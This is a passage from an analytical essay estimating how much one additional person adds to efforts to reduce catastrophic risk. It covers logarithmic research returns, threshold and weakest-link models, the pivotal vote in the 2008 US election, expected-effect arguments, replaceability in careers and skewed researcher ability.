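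Cotton-Barratt considers an even spread a reasonable approximation when beliefs about difficulty are smooth and no tenfold range has more than about a 30% probability. He gives two cases in which it fails. If a problem includes a routine part that is sure to take 1,000 units, no smaller amount can succeed, and the probability may cluster just above 1,000. If there is a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units, the probability spikes at that point. Near such a cluster or spike, one more person can be worth far more than the logarithmic formula implies.

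The figures also change once people know that the problem is still unsolved. If 1,000 people have worked on it without success, *D* must exceed 1,000, and the chance of success from one more unit becomes 1 ÷ [*z*(ln *y* − ln *z*)]. With a range of 10 to 100,000, the next person's contribution doubles from 2.2 to 4.3 per million. The higher figure applies to people who know only that the problem is unsolved, provided that they would have recognised a solution.

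### Fields with many problems

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should also be roughly logarithmic in a field such as medicine, which contains many separate problems. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the one before, but they take ten times as much effort to solve. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in total effort produces about the same benefit.

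The result does not depend much on working in that order. In one of his simulations, people worked on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The marginal return fell more slowly than under logarithmic returns because people concentrated on fewer problems as they solved the others. He doubts that this happens in most real fields, where research tends to raise new questions.

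A group that makes many proposals and uses only the best can also see similar curves. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that, for many distributions of quality, the expected gain grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of proposals. For a normal distribution, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm. In the normal case, if 1,000 people each made one proposal, the marginal contribution would be about 0.7 per million. Returns can be higher if a few proposals are vastly better than the rest and people can recognise them.

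Most of the evidence for logarithmic returns comes from comparing output with time. If effort grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so logarithmic returns imply steady progress. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred logarithmic returns from the fact that first-rate discoveries had accumulated steadily while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt, who reached the idea independently, adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising spending. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, makes a similar case from 170 years of steady gains in life expectancy and 50 years of improvement in weather forecasting.

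In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) analysed the largest data set, citations among 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. They found that an index of knowledge grew almost linearly while the number of publications grew exponentially. The index measures how much structure the citations give to the literature. It is new and ignores the papers' content. It is also the difference between two quantities built from logarithms, which may partly explain the nearly linear growth. Separately, Kang and colleagues examined 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof.

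Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested this more directly by comparing output with the number of people in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The measure of returns was the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic curve fitted except in the early phases of each discipline, when a square-root curve did better. A newcomer to a young discipline would then add half the average share, which is still a diminishing return but more than under the logarithmic curve. The relationship also fluctuated a good deal, and returns were constant or even increasing when measured by new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics.

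That last result shows how much the measure of output matters. According to an essay published by the OECD, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from 100 to 150. The annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues treat such a fall as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, but others reply that the same effort produced the same gain each year. For contributions stated per million, a steady absolute gain would count as constant returns.

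Economists usually estimate returns to research with an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

(1 ÷ *A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*)*I*^*λ*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the research effort at a given moment and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes the returns to effort at that moment, and *β* describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to current effort, which economists attribute partly to researchers duplicating each other's work ("stepping on toes"). They also warn that the data often cannot rule out *λ* = 0, which would mean research effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that, so the data are too weak to distinguish, say, a square root from a logarithm.

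Some of the apparent decline may also come from newcomers being less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the research sector expanded, and that this explains much of the fall in research productivity. If so, a newcomer who is as able as the existing members adds more than you would estimate from a curve based on headcount.

All this evidence concerns discoveries, drugs and crops, and nobody has a comparable data series for reductions in catastrophe risk. Diminishing returns of some kind are the reasonable default assumption for a research field past its earliest stage. A logarithmic curve is a convenient way to model them, but there is much less evidence for that exact shape.

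### Early and late entrants

The *N* in these curves can mean either the number of people now working or the total work done over the years. Suppose each of the 1,000 people works for ten years, and the field completes 10,000 person-years before the danger arrives and further work becomes useless. If returns are logarithmic and one more person working for ten years adds 1.4 per million, each person-year adds 0.14 per million.

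If others would later have done the same tasks anyway, a year's work by a pioneer adds as much as a year's work by a latecomer, because either one raises the final total from 10,000 person-years to 10,001. This is true even if the pioneer joins when the field has completed only 2,000 person-years, where the curve is steeper and a year's work may seem to be worth five times as much. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) accordingly treats the marginal chance of success as proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work before the deadline, past and future. The pioneer has more years to give, but each is worth the same 0.14 per million.

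The larger figure would be right if work attracted more work. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, total effort grows exponentially, and anyone who raises the total so far by 1% also raises the final total by 1%. One year of work added to 2,000 then leads to five more years by the deadline, worth 0.72 per million. He expects the truth to lie between the two models.

Early work is also worth more when nobody knows the deadline. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive after 4,000 person-years of work or after 20,000, and the logarithmic curve is otherwise the same. A year's work done now helps in both cases and is worth about 0.22 per million. A year's work done after the earlier date can help only if the danger comes late, so its value as judged today is 0.04 per million.

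In 2015 Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to compare preparing for advanced AI within 20 years with preparing for it 20 to 70 years away. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total, and that work done now would be 1.5 times as well targeted if it addressed the earlier problem. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so a unit of work on the earlier problem was worth about three times as much as a unit on the later one. Under the second model, work on the later problem was worth about one and a half times as much. Either result could easily reverse, because each quantity had only five to eight estimates, and those for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30.

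One more person can also add less when more people are already doing the work. If the useful work done in a year grows with the square root of that year's headcount, one more person adds four times as much in a year with 100 colleagues as in a year with 1,600. In his essay on when to do such work, Toby Ord adds that some research must be done in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He is unsure how many years ahead people need to start for this reason.

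Ord's main reason for waiting is that distant dangers are hard to foresee. Specific research done decades early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later, because it may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done with better tools. He thinks early effort is better spent choosing a direction, acquiring skills and recruiting, and suggests that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He was assuming that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He has since told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI is 2038, with a wide range on either side, which leaves recruits less time to do enough work to justify the effort of recruiting them.

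## What one more person adds when the outcome is all or nothing

Some projects, such as passing a bill or bringing a treaty into force, either succeed or fail. One more person can affect the outcome of such a project only by changing its chance of success, and how much they change it depends on how the project combines people's efforts.

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, something that benefits a whole community, is the sum of what individuals provide. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) considers two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest amount any individual provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people try for a single prize of overwhelming importance and any of them might win it.

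In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the three rules to the probability that a system works, and illustrates them with a city's defences. The summation rule holds if the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' total effort. The weakest-link rule holds if attackers will cross the wall at its lowest point. The best-shot rule holds if there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

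Many real projects are mixtures. In a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and writes the total as

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Summation gives every contribution a weight *w* of one. The weakest-link rule gives the smallest contribution a weight of one and the rest zero, and the best-shot rule gives the largest contribution a weight of one and the rest zero.

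For a project that succeeds or fails as a whole, these rules correspond to three conditions for success: enough people succeed, at least one person does, or everyone does.

### Enough people must succeed

Suppose a project needs *T* successes from *N* people, each of whom succeeds independently with probability *p*. One person's success is pivotal if exactly *T* − 1 of the others succeed. The probability of that is

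C(*N* − 1, *T* − 1) × *p*^(*T* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *T*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*.

If 1,000 people each succeed half the time and the project needs 500 successes, a person who succeeds has about a 2.5% chance of making the difference between the project's failure and success. The chance is this high because the total will be between 470 and 530 about 95% of the time, so each total near the middle is fairly likely. Since the person succeeds only half the time, taking part raises the group's chance of success by half of 2.5%, or about 1.3 percentage points.

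If success would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, the group lowers it by about one percentage point in expectation, and the average share is about 10 per million. Each person's marginal contribution is about 250 per million, 25 times as much, so the 1,000 marginal contributions add up to far more than the joint reduction, as Ana's and Ben's did.

The result changes drastically if the project needs 600 successes. The chance that one person's success is pivotal is then about 5.6 in 100 billion, because the group is almost certain to fail. If the project needs only 400, the chance is about 3.7 in 100 billion, because the group is almost certain to succeed. Even smaller changes in the threshold matter a great deal:

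| Successes the project needs | Group's chance of success | Average share of that chance (percentage points) | The thousandth person adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 51% | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 550 | 0.09% | 0.00009 | 0.009 |

These figures assume that everyone knows each person's chance of success to be exactly 50%. In practice, people's chances are uncertain and have common causes, such as a change of government that makes everybody's task harder. Suppose the common success rate is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%. The chance of being pivotal then falls from 2.5% to 0.5% if the project needs 500 successes, but rises to about 0.26% if it needs 600, more than 40 million times the earlier figure. When the number of successes needed is far from 500, the estimated chance of being pivotal therefore depends almost entirely on how sure the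 estimator is about the success rate.

### One success is enough

If *N* people make independent attempts and any one success is enough, the chance that the group succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The last attempt matters only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so it adds

*p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1).

If a group makes 1,000 attempts that each have a 0.3% chance of success, it succeeds about 95% of the time. That averages 0.095 percentage points per attempt, but the first attempt adds 0.3 points and the last adds only about 0.015. The amount each further attempt adds halves every 231 attempts. If the group's work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in expectation, the average share is 10 per million, and the last person adds about 1.6 per million.

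The three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe have this structure, so a layer adds less when the others are already strong.

Here too, the result depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is impossible to solve, and that otherwise each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 0.3% chance overall, but 1,000 attempts now succeed only about 50% of the time, and the last one adds about 0.0007 percentage points, a twentieth of the earlier figure. Another attempt of the same kind can help only if the problem is soluble, and in that case somebody else has almost certainly solved it already.

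### Every part must hold

If a system has *N* independent parts that each work with probability *q*, and it fails when any part fails, it works with probability *q*^*N*. With 100 safeguards that each hold 99% of the time, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. Someone who makes one safeguard perfect raises the overall chance to 0.99^99, or 37.0%.

That gain of about 0.4 percentage points is smaller than the average of 0.63, since perfecting all 100 safeguards would raise the chance by 63.4 points. The first person to perfect a safeguard adds 0.37 points, the fiftieth adds about 0.6 and the last adds 1. Each improvement adds more when more of the others are already in place, which is the opposite of what happens when one success is enough.

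A person's contribution also depends on what would happen to their safeguard without them. If it would hold 99% of the time anyway, a person who perfects it adds 0.37 points. If nobody else would have built it and the system can't work without it, the person who builds it to the 99% standard adds all 36.6 points, and so does each of the other 99 builders.

Weak safeguards deserve the most attention. If one safeguard holds only half the time and the other 99 each hold 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 hold is 18.5%. Raising the weak one from 50% to 60% adds 3.7 percentage points, while perfecting one of the others adds only 0.19. Under Hirshleifer's strict weakest-link rule, improving anything except the weakest safeguard adds nothing.

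The structure of a project also affects how much others are likely to do. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. People who hold back under the weakest-link rule reduce what they receive themselves, while under the best-shot rule they can hope that someone else will succeed. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed the corresponding predictions about free riding, or relying on others to contribute.

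In Varian's model, reliability depends on different people in each case. Under summation, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. With a weakest link, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level, because nobody gains by exceeding it. Larger groups are more likely to include people with very high and very low ratios, so they tend to be more reliable under summation and less reliable with a weakest link. These models describe people who weigh the benefits to themselves, so they fit a group of altruists less well. They still give a newcomer to a best-shot project some reason to check whether the other 999 people are really trying.

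### When the expected effect equals the average

People deciding whether to contribute often don't know where the threshold is or how close the group is to it. Philosophers including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan argue that this ignorance makes the expected effect of one act about equal to the average effect of acts of that kind.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the example of buying a chicken. A butcher doesn't order a new bird for each one sold, so most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But suppose that every *T*th purchase triggers an order for another *T* chickens. A shopper who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering the order, and the expected effect is

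(1 ÷ *T*) × *T* = 1 chicken.

The size of *T* cancels out. If *T* is 25, the shopper has a 4% chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, and if *T* is 10,000, the shopper has a 0.01% chance of causing 10,000 more to suffer.

The argument needs roughly even uncertainty about how far the total is from the next threshold. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, notes that being equally unsure about the threshold and about what other people will do is not enough. Someone could be ignorant of both and still have reason to think the total will be far from the threshold, for instance because the system's designer wanted a safety margin. In a risk project, a manager who keeps recruiting until success looks safe creates this kind of margin.

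Kagan's shoppers pass one threshold after another, while a project to prevent a catastrophe may have only one. For a single threshold, the average share is the chance that the group has reached it, divided by the number of people, while the marginal contribution depends on the chance that the group is exactly one person short. Suppose that everyone contributes reliably and that reaching the threshold lowers the risk by two percentage points. In each of the following cases, 1,000 people have an even chance of reaching it and an average share of 10 per million, but one more person adds a different amount:

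| Where the threshold might be | One more person adds (per million) |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 1 to 2,000 people, evenly | 10 |
| Anywhere from 501 to 1,500 people, evenly | 20 |
| Anywhere from 901 to 1,100 people, evenly | 100 |
| From 10 to 100,000 people, evenly on a logarithmic scale | 2.2 |

The marginal contribution equals the average only in the first case. The chance of success there rises in a straight line from zero, so the project behaves like the linear curve of the previous section even though its outcome is all or nothing. If people know that success takes at least 501 contributors, the first 500 achieve nothing by themselves, and everyone after them adds more than the average. In the last case, Cotton-Barratt's problem of unknown difficulty, the contribution falls below the average because much of the probability lies at thresholds the group has already passed.

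Hedden also gives a case where the expected-value argument fails completely, though it requires an infinite group. If a disaster happens only when infinitely many people flip a switch, no single person's flip can change the outcome, so each person's chance of being pivotal is zero.

### Buffers

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2019), Mark Budolfson argues against Singer, Kagan and others who appeal to expected effects. He objects that people often know enough to be confident that they are nowhere near a threshold. Buffers in supply chains make production less sensitive to what individuals buy. For example, a wholesaler may sell surplus chicken to a dog food maker, and a rancher may respond to a bad market by feeding the herd less rather than keeping fewer cattle.

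Hedden discusses Budolfson's example of Richard, who prints T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. On average he prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells, but buying one has practically no expected effect on how many he prints, because sales have never come near 18,000.

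Budolfson is right about Richard, and Hedden accepts that no argument can show in advance, whatever the evidence, that a person's expected effect is close to the average. He replies that shoppers know much less about real markets. To work out how close they are to a threshold, they would need detailed information about total demand and how the buffers work, which not even industry experts have. Shoppers who know only that buffers exist can infer that the thresholds are further apart. Kagan's calculation already allows for this, because a threshold that people cross less often has a larger effect when they do cross it.

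Budolfson denies that the effects always grow to compensate. He thinks that even if one purchase raised the price of animals by a cent somewhere in the supply chain, ranchers would hardly change how many they raise. Hedden answers that this holds at most in the short term. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less to invest next year, and may lead a few to quit or discourage others from entering the business. One shopper is very unlikely to cause such a change, but a small chance of it still counts towards the expected effect.

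People working to reduce catastrophic risk know more about some projects than others. A campaigner who can count the votes for a bill is in much the same position as Richard's customers. If the bill needs 50 votes and 70 legislators have firmly promised theirs, persuading one more adds almost nothing. A researcher on an open scientific problem usually has no comparable count, so the even-uncertainty assumption is easier to defend.

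Knowing about a buffer also changes the estimate for whole groups. In the project that needs 400 successes from 1,000 people who each succeed half the time, removing one person makes practically no difference. Removing 100 people raises the chance of failure only to about 0.04%, so the group is nearly as dispensable as any one of its members. But removing 200 raises it to about 49%. The buffer covers only the first hundred or so departures, so anyone who leaves because the project can spare them is relying on others not to leave for the same reason.

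### One vote in the 2008 presidential election

Elections are the best place to check estimates of one person's chance of being decisive, because polls show roughly how far each side is from the threshold. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. Each state's voters choose electors, and the candidate with a majority of electors nationally wins. One vote is therefore decisive only if the state's electors decide the national result and the other votes in the state are tied.

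They used a forecast from late October, based on the latest polls, to simulate the election 10,000 times. The simulations allowed for national swings, so an error in one state's polls tended to come with errors in others. For each state, they counted how often the other states were close enough for its electors to matter. They used the average and spread of the state's vote margin in those simulations to calculate the chance of an exact tie. Multiplying the two gave the chance that a single vote would be decisive.

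A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the decisive vote, about six times the average of 1 in 60 million for a randomly selected American voter. In safe states such as New York, California and Texas, the chance was closer to 1 in a billion, roughly a seventeenth of the average. Because voters know which state they live in, their state's figure is a better estimate for them than the average.

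Large states' electors were more likely to be crucial than small states', but their voters were less likely to tie. California's 55 electors had an 18% chance of being crucial, but even then the chance of a tie among its voters was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire's few electors had less than a 1% chance of being crucial, but if they were, the chance of a tie was 1 in 70,000.

Groups of voters had correspondingly larger chances. Getting 1,000 extra supporters to the polls in New Mexico had a 1.3% chance of changing the state's result if its electors were crucial, and the chance that they would be crucial was 1.2%. Multiplying these gives about a 1 in 6,000 chance of changing the national result. If the extra supporters had been chosen at random across the country, 10,000 would have been needed for the same chance.

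There have been too few presidential elections to check a calculation like this by counting ties or even close results. For smaller elections, researchers can count how many in a large sample had margins below 1,000 votes and divide by 2,000 to estimate how often there is an exact tie. Gelman and Sides later found that the forecasts came within three percentage points of the actual result in 39 of the 50 states, which supports the forecasts but doesn't directly confirm the tiny probabilities.

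The estimates for close states are much more reliable than those for safe ones. To allow for unexpected shocks, Gelman and colleagues used a distribution that makes extreme results more likely than a normal distribution does. In Ohio, this changed the chance of a decisive vote only from 1 in 29 million to 1 in 32 million. In Utah, which was far from the national median, the chance rose from about 1 in a million billion to 1 in 5 billion. The estimate for the 1,000 people who needed 600 successes was similarly sensitive to the choice of model. When a model puts someone's chance of being pivotal at one in a trillion, the chance that the model is wrong usually matters more than the estimate itself.

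### Blurred thresholds and tiny differences

Many people object that one vote never decides a large election, because a result that close would lead to recounts and lawsuits. Gelman and colleagues cite earlier work to reply that a more elaborate model, with a grey area around the tie, gives about the same answer.

Suppose, for example, that a court decides any election with a margin of 100 votes or fewer, and that each extra vote raises a candidate's chance in court by half a percentage point. A vote is about 200 times as likely to fall in this disputed range as it was to fall exactly on a sharp threshold, but it then changes the chance of winning by 1/200 instead of deciding the outcome. These two factors cancel, so the vote's expected effect is roughly unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a treaty that gradually gains authority as more countries sign it.

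The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts appeals to expected value more broadly. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she thinks these cases offer either an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, or a chance of making only a very tiny one. She cites Budolfson's buffers as an objection to relying on the small chances. The tiny differences raise another problem, which Parfit illustrated with a group of torturers. Each flips a switch that increases the current through a victim by too little for the victim to notice, but together they cause agony. If no single switch makes the pain worse, there is no threshold for anyone to cross.

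Kagan holds that at least one act must make a difference. Nefsky objects that he is just dismissing the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into a non-heap, although removing enough grains does. Hedden sides with Kagan on the torturers. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, and it isn't. So at least one switch makes the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell which. It may be vague whether a state counts as painful, but what matters morally is how painful it is.

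As in the example of the black and white balls, this difficulty mostly doesn't arise for catastrophe risk. Hedden allows one exception to Kagan's view. Two outcomes may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, so a series of steps could lead from a good outcome to a bad one without any step making things worse. He argues that consequentialists can still condemn such steps if they adopt a suitable rule for choosing between outcomes on a par. This problem concerns the value of outcomes, and it doesn't arise where people agree that the catastrophe is worse than its absence.

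### Tipping points

Even when a threshold clearly exists, past results can be a poor guide to what the next person will add. Côté and Steuwer (2022) call this the problem of marginalism in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. Charity evaluators in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good, often use the results of earlier donations to estimate what the next dollar will achieve. Côté and Steuwer call this method "myopic marginalism" and argue that it works only when benefits grow smoothly with the size of a programme.

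In one example, a farmer wants to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. The first worker can't move it alone. If the farmer judged the next worker by the first, he would conclude that workers are useless and leave the lump where it is. But the second worker would have produced the entire result, even though she is no better at lifting than the first.

Unlike the farmer, who knows that two workers are enough, people who try to end a harmful custom rarely know how many others they must persuade. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Families had followed the custom because everyone else did, and those who stopped early harmed their daughters' chances of marriage. Persuading one more family can therefore do immediate harm, unless that family brings the total to the tipping point, in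 which case persuading it brings all the benefits of ending the custom.

Kagan's reasoning would seem to apply here, since nobody knows where the tipping point is, but Côté and Steuwer think that people know too little to use it. People can say in advance only that the number of contributors needed lies between one and the whole population, and past cases may be too few or too different to narrow that range.

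The chance that one more person tips the outcome depends heavily on how we represent uncertainty about the threshold. Suppose that a community has 1,000 families and that ten have given up a custom without causing the rest to follow. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of the remaining numbers, the eleventh family has about a 0.1% chance of tipping the rest. If the uncertainty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance is about 2%, or twenty times higher. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, so someone who uses the expected-effect argument for a single unknown threshold has to defend the choice between them or give a range.

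Côté and Steuwer do not conclude that such work is ineffective. A method that registers a programme's success only once it reaches the tipping point will give even a good programme a low rating at every earlier stage. They regard comparisons between lumpy and smooth programmes as incomplete, so donors may reasonably choose either. They also allow cruder evidence, such as whether an organisation sets plausible goals and meets them, and accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others. The problem is smaller when people know the threshold in advance. A water treatment plant is useless until someone has paid its fixed costs, but engineers can say what those costs are, and a donor can see how much money is still needed.

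## Adjusting for replacement, ability and harm

On the logarithmic curve, adding one person to the group of 1,000 lowers the risk by 1.4 per million. This estimate assumes that the newcomer makes the group one person larger, has average ability and does work that helps. A given person may instead take a post that someone else would have filled, be much better or worse than average, or do harm.

### If someone else would have filled the post

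*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves only one extra life a week. In the running example, a newcomer whose replacement would have been nine tenths as good adds 0.14 per million instead of 1.4.

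The example assumes that the charity is certain to fill the post and that the other candidate does nothing useful instead. To relax both assumptions, let *a* be what the newcomer would contribute in the post, *b* what the other candidate would contribute there, *d* what that candidate would contribute elsewhere, and *q* the probability that the employer would have filled the post without the newcomer. The newcomer's counterfactual contribution is then

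*a* − *q*(*b* − *d*).

If the two candidates are equally good, and either would contribute 1.4 per million in the post, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the other candidate would have filled the post | What that candidate adds elsewhere (per million) | Newcomer's contribution (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

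Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) point out in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that the two effects tend to offset each other. Someone who is easy to replace frees an able person for other work, while someone who is hard to replace does work that nobody else would have done. They add that this fails if there is no other good post for the displaced person. That person could still donate part of their salary, but this may achieve much less.

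80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, originally made replaceability one of its main ideas. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd withdrew much of that emphasis in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He apologised for sometimes presenting the idea too simply, which he feared had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs. He wrote that employers often can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and that their first choice is often much better than their second. For example, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had more than a hundred applicants with very strong CVs in one hiring round. According to Koehler and colleagues, it gave 12 of them a trial and hired only five, although it could have afforded more.

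### How many jobs one applicant creates

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs come into being when one more person is willing to do a certain kind of work. The extra applicant lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for different jobs. The expected number of extra jobs is

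*e*_D ÷ (*e*_D + *e*_S),

where *e*_D and *e*_S are the percentages by which employers' demand for workers and the supply of workers respond to a 1% change in wages. If the two are equal, one applicant creates half a job on average. As with Kagan's chickens, most applications change nothing, but now and then one leads an employer to create a whole post.

The article suggests that the number is close to zero where a regulator limits the number of posts, as with British barristers. It is below a half in banking and consultancy, because workers can easily move to other industries. It is perhaps between a half and one in charities, whose staff are less willing to leave, and close to one in very specialised posts. These are informed guesses, because economists have measured the responses in very few industries.

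Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objects that some employers, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire every sufficiently good applicant they can find, so a new recruit there displaces nobody. A commenter replies that such firms will raise their standards as more people enter the industry, so the long-run effect is probably closer to what supply and demand predict. In another comment, Todd estimates that each entrant to an ordinary labour market adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs. By 2020 his guess for the average was 0.5, which would reduce 1.4 per million to 0.7.

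Todd also counts diminishing returns as part of replaceability, because the hundred-thousandth doctor does less good than the average one. The logarithmic curve already allows for this, so the 1.4 needs no further reduction for it.

### The chain of displacement

A displaced candidate may take another job and displace someone else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect" and criticises analyses that consider only the first replacement.

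Suppose Dina takes a post that would have gone to Emil. Emil takes a different post in the same field, which would have gone to Farah, and Farah leaves for unrelated work. In either post, Dina would contribute 1.4 per million, Emil 1.2 and Farah 0.5. The field gains 0.2 from having Dina instead of Emil in one post and 0.7 from having Emil instead of Farah in the other, for a total of 0.9. Someone who compared Dina only with Emil would count only the 0.2, which is less than a quarter of the total.

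Emil's contribution cancels out because he works in the field either way. However long the chain is, Dina's effect is her own contribution minus that of whoever ends up leaving the field, provided that each person would contribute as much in one post as in the other. If the chain ends at a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, nobody leaves and Dina's effect is her full contribution of 1.4. If people are better suited to some posts than others, each move along the chain also raises or lowers Dina's effect.

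### Money that releases other money

MacAskill thinks that donors are much harder to replace than charity workers. If Sophie took a high-paying job and gave away most of her salary, the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have given little. He estimates that a typical graduate could make 40 times as much difference this way as by working for a charity. Replacement accounts for only a factor of two in that estimate, because half the benefit of Sophie's own charity work would have happened without her. The remaining factor of 20 comes from her donations, which could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined.

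His argument shows that Sophie's replacement in the job would not have given the money, but another donor might still have funded the same project. The formula for posts applies here too. Suppose her donation pays for work that lowers the risk by 1 per million. There is an 80% chance that a foundation would have paid for it otherwise, and the foundation can instead spend the money on work worth 0.6 per million. Her contribution is

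1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68 per million.

If the foundation would instead spend the money on something that does not lower the risk, her contribution falls to 0.2. A donor who gives to a project that a large foundation was about to fund is therefore mostly paying for the foundation's next-best grant.

### Skewed ability

A few researchers produce much of the scientific output. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this pattern implies that about 61% of authors write only one and that the mean is 3.2 papers. Many of those with one paper are presumably students or others who soon left research, so output varies less among people who stay. Svein Kyvik found in 1989 that about a fifth of the tenured staff at Norwegian universities produced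 half the output, and that the more productive half produced almost 85%. If output follows a lognormal distribution, these shares imply a mean roughly one and a half times the median.

Counting papers probably understates the differences in what researchers achieve, since one important result may be worth more than dozens of minor ones. It can also overstate them, because the head of a laboratory often shares authorship of work that others mostly did. Nobody has measured how unevenly people contribute to lowering catastrophe risk, but their contributions are unlikely to be equal.

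Suppose that out of every ten possible newcomers, nine would each lower the risk by 0.5 per million and one would lower it by 9.5. The mean is 1.4, nearly three times the median. A newcomer with no idea which of the ten they are should expect to contribute

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 1.4 per million,

even though they will most likely contribute about a third of that. The small chance of being the exceptional one makes up the difference. Someone who learns that they are one of the nine should use 0.5, since they no longer have that chance.

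Exam results, job offers and colleagues' opinions are all evidence of a person's ability, and after several years in a field that person should usually have a better estimate than the mean. If Kyvik's figures applied, someone who knew only that they were in the less productive half would use 0.3 times the average, or 0.42 per million, and someone in the top fifth would use 2.5 times the average, or 3.5 per million. People can misjudge the evidence, and Koehler and colleagues report that many overestimate their chances of succeeding in a career while many others underestimate them.

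Skew in ability also affects how much better the successful applicant is than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) argues that applying for a job that already has many applicants can still be worthwhile, depending on how ability varies among them. If ability is normally distributed, the average gap between the best two falls from 0.54 standard deviations among ten applicants to 0.36 among 100.

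A lognormal distribution gives a different result. If the logarithm of ability has a standard deviation of one, the best two of ten applicants are typically about 4.7 and 2.7 times as productive as the median applicant. The best two of 100 are about 12.3 and 8.6 times as productive. The gap between them is almost twice as large as with ten applicants, although the runner-up is 70% as productive as the winner, up from 58%. Employers can't measure ability perfectly, so the real gap between the person they choose and the runner-up is smaller.

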